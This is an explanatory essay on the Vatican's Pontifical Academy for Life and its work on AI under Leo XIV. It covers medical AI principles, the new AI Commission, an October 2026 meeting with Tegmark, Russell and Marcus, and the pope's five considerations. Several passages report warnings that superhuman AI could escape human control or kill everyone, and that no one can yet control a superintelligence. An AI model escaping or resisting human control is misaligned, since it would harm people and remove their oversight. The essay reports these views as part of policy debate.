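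In *Message of the Holy Father Leo XIV to participants*, Leo XIV (2025) compared the new technology with the industrial revolution "in some respects" but called it more pervasive because it changes how people think and see one another. He wrote that people now treat machines as conversation partners and risk forgetting the faces around them. He judged AI in health care by whether it improves both the treatment and the relationship between patient and carer. He also mentioned the "vast economic interests" in medicine and technology and the resulting fight for control, and asked for cooperation across borders.

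After the congress, Pegoraro warned against turning health and illness into "mere numerical data". He said the Church had to understand how tools like ChatGPT work and whether they are transparent, free of bias and non-discriminatory, rather than immediately call them good or bad. *Medical professionals gather in the Vatican to discuss AI and healthcare* (Giribaldi, 2025) also quoted Otmar Kloiber, secretary general of the World Medical Association, who warned that AI could become a cheap form of care for people who cannot afford a doctor.

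### Six principles and one missed diagnosis

Pegoraro and Bernard Ars, the president of FIAMC, signed the congress's final document, the Holy See Press Office's *Statement for the International Congress AI and Medicine* (2025). Some of it sounds more like Ars, who had said before the congress that doctors must not let AI mesmerise them. The statement similarly warns physicians not to be "hypnotized" by AI. It centres on six principles for medical practice.

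Suppose, for example, that a hospital buys software that checks images of skin for cancer, and that its developer trained it almost entirely on photographs of pale skin. A woman with dark skin comes in with a mark on the sole of her foot. The software rates it harmless, her doctor agrees, and a year later she has advanced melanoma.

*Clinical oversight* is the first principle. AI must stay subordinate to the physician's reasoning, and treatment decisions "must always remain with the human person", a phrase the signatories take from *Antiqua et nova*. The woman's doctor should have examined the foot herself and questioned the result. If she only glanced at the screen and clicked, a human made the decision in name only. Pegoraro and Ars clearly want more than that, since they ask for "meaningful and adequate" supervision. They do not say how much checking is adequate for a doctor with forty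 patients to see that day. They also do not say what she should do once she knows that the software is right more often than she is, since overruling it will then sometimes harm the patient.

Under *transparency*, physicians should be able to understand and explain how the software reached its recommendation. Here a doctor who asked why the mark scored as harmless might have noticed that the system was relying on contrasts it had learned from pale skin. The signatories write that black-box algorithms "risk undermining trust" and may cause doctors to lose their skills, but they do not forbid them. A strict reading of the principle would deny patients a tool that finds more cancers if nobody could explain it, while a looser one would let a hospital rely on good trial results, as doctors have long done with some medicines they only partly understand. The statement does not ask for a table of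 error rates by skin colour, which would probably have protected the woman better than an explanation of the algorithm.

The principle on *bias* applies most directly to the case. In it, the signatories warn that incomplete data can perpetuate disparities in care, and they tell clinicians to watch for this and press for representative data. That is a lot to ask of clinicians, who normally never see the training data. The company does see it, and the hospital could refuse to buy without a test on its own patients, but the signatories give neither a specific duty under this principle.

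The principle of *privacy and consent* applies to collecting better data from patients. Pegoraro and Ars say that patients who share their data may be contributing to the common good, provided they do so freely and the use meets legal and ethical standards. To repair the software, the company needs many more photographs of dark skin. If the people it left out the first time do not trust it with their records, they can refuse under this principle, and the gap in the data will remain.

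*Responsibility and liability* is the most practical of the six. The signatories want to distinguish errors caused by a doctor's improper use from those that are the responsibility of the hospital that "manages and sets the instrument", or of the AI company. This works when one party is at fault. In the melanoma case all three contributed, because the company chose the photographs, the hospital did not test the product on its own population, and the doctor did not look closely. The statement has no rule for dividing the blame among them or for deciding who compensates the woman during the dispute. Under the same heading, the signatories tell physicians to warn patients about using generative AI as a psychological adviser.

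The last principle, *access and fairness*, requires that all patients benefit, wherever they live and whatever they earn. The woman had access to the software but got less from it than a pale-skinned patient would have. The principle is harder to apply to a rural clinic that has no skin specialist and may have to choose between flawed software and nothing. Kloiber's warning about cheap care applies there, but leaving people undiagnosed also harms them.

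### Ability or responsibility

Pegoraro said in his Lateran speech that AI can be "a precious aid" but "cannot decide on its own what is right". He added, "This responsibility remains ours." The first remark sounds like a claim about what machines can do, while the second is about who must answer for the result.

Pegoraro had already argued in the 2023 lecture that a machine calculates and only a person is able to exercise moral discernment. This is open to challenge. Software that ranks patients for the last intensive-care bed puts one life ahead of another, whatever the process is called. A chatbot can also defend a moral judgement and revise it when somebody attacks the principle behind it, which at least resembles the self-reflection Pegoraro reserved for humans. He could answer, as Leo does in the encyclical, that the resemblance is only imitation. But that answer depends on what happens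 inside the machine, and hospitals have to decide whether to use such software before philosophers settle that question.

The claim about responsibility is stronger, because it would hold even if a machine judged better than most people. A program cannot give a harmed patient damages or a meaningful apology, so some person or institution has to answer for the harm. The November statement lends this some support, since it attributes possible fault to doctors, hospitals and companies, although it also mentions failures "of the algorithm". Pegoraro does not separate the claim about responsibility from the one about ability. In 2023 he based human responsibility on the human capacity for moral conscience. He would do better to argue for responsibility separately, since progress in AI could weaken the argument from ability without affecting the argument for responsibility.

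Both claims are harder to apply to AI agents, systems that work through long tasks without a person checking each step. An agent might reschedule several hundred hospital appointments overnight and, in doing so, delay a scan for a suspected tumour by three weeks. The hospital would still be responsible, because it chose to run the agent and set its limits, but no person would have decided to delay the scan. If treatment decisions must always remain with a human person, someone has to recognise in advance that moving a scan can be a treatment decision, and instruct the agent to stop and request approval. Pegoraro's position seems to require such planning, as well as checks early enough to undo mistakes. He has not discussed such systems, so it is unclear whether he would accept a person answering for decisions they never saw.

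Pope Leo XIV (2026) was more definite in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, a speech of 30 October. He said that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under effective, informed and responsible human control. "Informed" is the hardest of these conditions to meet when an AI agent works overnight, because the supervisor has to read the agent's log and not just sign it.

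### Superintelligence, extinction and a pause

Pegoraro does not appear to have spoken publicly about superintelligence (AI that would surpass human abilities), human extinction, or a pause in AI development, though others have raised these issues with the Church. According to a report carried by the Diocese of Scranton, the physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on extreme risks, told a forum that the Church must advocate pausing work on superintelligence. Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI* reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned the Academy's October 2026 meeting that developers were pursuing machines that might kill everyone. Pegoraro's comment quoted in that article was about dialogue and the common good.

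People close to the Vatican can discuss the subject. In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, Benanti argued that there is a moral duty to ensure that AI never becomes humanity's master. Pegoraro may agree, or he may think the matter lies outside a bioethicist's competence. In July 2025, when he could have named any AI issue as the biggest, he chose data. Neither that answer nor his 2023 preference for direction over restraint is enough to conclude that he opposes a pause.

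## What has the Academy done about AI under Leo XIV, and how much influence does it have?

When Leo XIV appointed Pegoraro in May 2025, Religion News Service reported that the pope wanted to prioritise AI and was using the Academy to do it. A year later, Leo approved a new body to coordinate the Vatican's work on AI. The Academy got one of its seven places, and another department was put in charge. In October 2026 the Academy held its main AI event since then, bringing prominent critics of the AI industry to the Vatican to talk to the new body and the pope.

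### The AI Commission

Leo approved the new body, the Inter-Dicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence, on 3 May 2026 in an audience with Cardinal Michael Czerny. Czerny heads the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, the Vatican's department for social questions such as poverty and migration. The Vatican published the founding text on 16 May, the day after Leo signed *Magnifica humanitas*. In *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi*, Czerny (2026) attributed the decision to the recent acceleration in the use of AI and its potential effects "on humanity as a whole".

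Four of the seven members are the dicasteries for human development, doctrine, culture and education, and communication. The other three are the pontifical academies for Life, of Sciences and of Social Sciences. The head of each institution appoints its representative, so Pegoraro chooses the Academy's. The pope must approve any change to the list of members.

Czerny's dicastery coordinates the Commission for the first year, and the pope can extend that term. He will then assign the role to one of the seven members for a year at a time, so the Academy could coordinate from 2027 if he picks it. The coordinator has little power. It helps the members work together and exchange information about their AI projects, including policies on the Holy See's own use of AI, but the founding text doesn't let it veto another member's conference or publication.

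The Commission first met on 17 June. According to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026), the members described their work on AI and broadly agreed that the Commission should coordinate AI work and reflection inside the Holy See and be a point of reference for the many AI initiatives the Church supports. They discussed tentative first tasks. They might map existing initiatives, collect the themes each office considers important, and work on guidelines for using AI within the Holy See. Someone also suggested that a website could be useful. If the Commission needs to map the Vatican's AI initiatives, the Vatican's offices probably knew little about each other's projects.

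The 2025 headline therefore looks overstated. Leo could have made the Academy the first coordinator, but he chose the department responsible for the social teaching that began with *Rerum novarum*. That choice fits his statements on AI, which are more about work, war and private power than about medicine. The Academy is also not the Vatican's only link to the AI companies. Anthropic lists Bishop Paul Tighe of the culture and education department as a contributor to the document that guides Claude, and the Vatican City State website identifies him as a member of the Commission. Still, in 2026 Leo gave Pegoraro's old post of chancellor to Andrea Ciucci, who had worked on AI ethics, and the coordinating role will rotate.

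### The Academy and the encyclical

There is little public evidence that the Academy helped write *Magnifica humanitas*, though popes seldom name the people who draft for them. Pegoraro did not speak at the encyclical's launch, and he opened the Academy's conference with Deloitte the same day.

The encyclical's text also does little to show whether the Rome Call influenced it. In paragraph 71, Leo asks for "independent checks, transparency regarding algorithms, equitable access to data and avenues for recourse". The Rome Call also includes transparency, but by 2026 so did almost every other document on AI ethics. The Call does not include independent checks or avenues for recourse, which would have been more distinctive similarities. When Pegoraro said that the Call had found "very strong confirmation", he was claiming that others now agreed with it, not that it had shaped the pope's letter.

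### The meeting of 30 October 2026

The Academy organised the October meeting with the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that wants the leading AI developers to stop and that published an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. This was a change from 2020, when the Academy launched the Rome Call with Microsoft and IBM.

The Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) described the gathering as a chance for the Vatican's AI commission to engage with experts. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who was there, recalls in *Report from the Vatican* (2026) a small private meeting just before the group's audience with the pope, and mentions recommendations "for what the commission might put forward". So the guests were there to advise as well as to explain. The Academy had invited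 them, and this is probably the clearest example of its influence on AI policy in the Vatican, since it can decide whom the commission's other six members hear.

The recommendations came from Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs the institute. In remarks Catholic Culture took from the Academy's press release, he said heads of AI companies had predicted that "AI will be in charge, not humans", and that the Vatican could help steer development onto "a better pro-human path". He had been more definite at a Vatican forum in October 2024, where, McLellan reported, he said the Church must call for a pause in work on superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AI that surpasses people across many tasks), "at least until maybe one day someone will figure out" how to control it.

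Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who leads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, said the leading developers are trying to build superhuman machines and "admit" that success could well kill everyone. He wanted them to change course before it was too late and work on systems "guaranteed to remain under control".

Some people inside the companies say this. The Catholic Herald's *Cardinal Parolin on AI* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI reliably do what people intend, known as alignment science. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and wrote that his company did not yet have a plan to solve the problem for superintelligence. His estimate was personal, and "admit" fits individual researchers like him better than it fits the companies. His second statement also shows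 how demanding Russell's word "guaranteed" is. If nobody knows how to guarantee control of a superhuman system, Russell's standard amounts to a ban on building one until somebody does.

According to Marcus, Valérie Pisano, who has led the Montreal AI institute Mila, argued that people mistake the present course of AI for something inevitable. Marcus spoke after the other three and agreed with all of them, including Russell's view that the current path is "untenable". He then turned to what intelligence is, a question that interested him more as a cognitive scientist. He said it has many components, such as verbal and mathematical ability and control of the body. Marcus has argued for years that the neural networks behind today's AI lack important parts of human intelligence, which makes him a slightly unusual ally for Russell, whose main fear is that the developers will succeed.

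"The value of this meeting lies precisely in bringing different perspectives into dialogue," Pegoraro said. He added that scientists, institutions and the Church share the question of how to keep AI at the service of the human person and the common good. His remarks, made as host, did not commit the Academy to anything Russell or Tegmark had proposed. The perspectives were less varied than he suggested, since the four speakers whose views are public all think the industry is on the wrong course.

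### The pope's five considerations

Leo received the group in the Apostolic Palace. He told them he thought they shared a certain unease about how AI was developing, and that people could see the right direction but not enough was being done to move in it. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* quotes him thanking them for their "ideas and proposals for the future". He then offered five considerations, referring to the encyclical.

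The first was that the future of AI "is not pre-determined", which is close to what Pisano had said that morning. People make the technology, so they have a duty to guide it, change it and, when necessary, reject its applications. Leo said those who treat AI as a race look only at the finish line and forget those left behind. He also said a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control.

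His second point was that machines are "tools, not persons". He quoted the encyclical's claim that AI does not experience anything, then made a newer argument that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity". Suppose an AI agent empties a pensioner's bank account by mistake. If the law treats the agent as a person, the company that sold it may tell her to sue the agent, which owns nothing. A lawyer might answer that companies are legal persons too, and that a law could require AI systems to carry insurance. Leo's argument also works better against legal personhood than against rights, because it doesn't address someone who wants to protect AI systems because they might suffer. Leo can answer that person only with his claim that machines feel nothing.

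Third, Leo said some decisions "must never be delegated". He worried that a person on a target list or in a border control database becomes a mere data point. The Italian version of the speech is milder here, with a list of suspects instead of a target list. The versions also differ on decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. In English these must stay under human "oversight", while the Italian has *controllo*, which can mean either supervision or control. The distinction matters for weapons, because an officer who watches a screen while a system picks its own targets is overseeing it but may have very little control. Immediately after this, Leo demanded that AI be "disarmed", and he encouraged the governments due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons.

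The fourth consideration was that AI must serve the common good, with its benefits shared fairly and above all with those most in need. Leo cited paragraphs 71 and 72 of his encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, where he applies the principle of subsidiarity, the Catholic rule that higher authorities should not take over what families, local communities and associations can do for themselves. Popes have often used it to protect people from an overbearing state. Leo argues that in the digital world, large technology companies have replaced the state as the highest level, because they set the terms on which people find work, reach services and get noticed. The principle therefore now also requires states and transnational institutions to step in so that schools, universities and local groups have a voice in these decisions.

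Leo thought his last point might be the most pressing. He said people already know many of the principles AI should follow but lack institutions, especially international ones, that can put them into practice. He wanted shared standards and independent oversight so that people can examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain a remedy for harm. He did not say whether this calls for a new agency or a stronger UN, or what power an international body should have over a company that refuses to cooperate. Paragraph 64 of the encyclical, which he cited, is no more specific. It invites everyone to think of more effective international institutions that still respect the diversity of nations.

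### How far the pope agrees with Russell and Tegmark

None of the five considerations includes a call to stop building superhuman AI. Leo came closest in the first, where he said people must sometimes reject applications of AI. A government could follow that advice by banning autonomous weapons or automated border decisions while still letting laboratories train ever more capable models. Russell and Tegmark object to the training itself, because they think a sufficiently capable system could escape control regardless of its intended use.

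Still, Leo's preference for reliable systems over powerful ones could take him close to their position. According to Hubinger, nobody can yet control a superintelligence. If so, a regulator that refused to license any system whose consequences its makers could not adequately foresee or control would not let any company build one. Leo did not draw that conclusion, and he may have been talking about priorities rather than proposing a rule.

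Leo does take the danger seriously. On a flight home from France a month earlier, a reporter asked him what the United States and China should do about catastrophic risks from AI, which President Trump had called a hoax. ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes him as saying that the experts' concerns "should be taken seriously" and that "we can't just sit back and pretend nothing is going to happen". He also said that he was not in panic mode and slept at night. He proposed bringing political leaders, AI leaders and social organisations together to look at what is happening and what might come. The same report says the encyclical called for slowing the technology down, which is weaker than a pause.

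Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's Secretary of State, had taken a similar position in September at a conference at the Italian parliament. He said he worried about countries that "want to go it alone", and he asked for common rules that everyone helps to make. He thought "the future of humanity is really at stake", The Catholic Herald reported. The Holy See has therefore come to share much of the scientists' alarm, but it wants governments to negotiate rules and has not adopted Tegmark's request for a pause.

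### The Rome Call since 2025

The Academy continues to promote the Rome Call. The head of the FAO, one of the first signatories, spoke at the Academy's conference in May 2026, and the AI Commission discussed the Call at its first meeting. The Academy is also involved in a project called AI4Peace. It issued an international call for papers for the project's 2026 edition with the Pontifical Lateran University and the Rome office of the University for Peace, a UN-backed institution. The call for papers appeared on the Rome Call for AI Ethics website. This work is academic and involves no new commitments from the companies that signed the Rome Call. It is unclear whether any more companies have joined since 2025.

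An obvious objection to the Call is that its principles are voluntary and it provides for no audits or penalties. A company can sign it, benefit from the association with the Vatican, and still sell a system whose decisions it cannot explain, risking at most some embarrassment if someone notices.

The Academy's defenders can reply that a voluntary text was the most it could offer, because it had no power to make law. The Call did say that some uses of AI need legal regulation. It may also help people inside the companies that signed it, since an engineer who thinks a product is unfair can point to her employer's promise. These benefits are small and depend on companies taking their signatures seriously.

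Leo concedes most of the objection in his fifth consideration. He told a meeting organised by the Academy, which had spent six years promoting a list of principles, that the principles are largely known but the institutions are missing. He probably did not intend this as a criticism, and the Call can be seen as a first stage that prepared for building those institutions. But the Academy is much better suited to that first stage. It can convene people and publish texts, while independent oversight needs staff, access to the companies' systems and legal authority, which have to come from governments. The Academy could by itself ask the signatories to accept the independent checks that Leo describes in paragraph 71, and even a refusal would be informative.

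### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

The talks that Leo mentioned on 30 October were the first test of whether governments would act on one of his demands. They took place at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or needlessly cruel. The heads of the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross took a similar position to the pope's in an August statement, quoted in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026). They warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines", and urged governments to use the conference to open negotiations on a legally binding agreement.

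On 21 November, the governments agreed to begin work on international rules on autonomous weapons and gave experts two years to write a text, as *The Science Diplomat* reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The governments left open whether the rules would be binding. The United States had wanted a slower process leading to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also opposed binding rules.

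This was the kind of concrete step Leo had asked for, but it may not lead to a ban. It would also be hard to credit Leo with it, because governments had been discussing these weapons for 13 years, and the UN and the Red Cross had been calling for prohibitions since 2023. The Academy played an even smaller part, because the Holy See is a party to the convention and its diplomats speak for it in Geneva. The Academy gave Leo an occasion to make his appeal three weeks before the decision. If the experts produce a nonbinding text, it will be much the same kind of document for armies as the Rome Call has been for AI companies since 2020.
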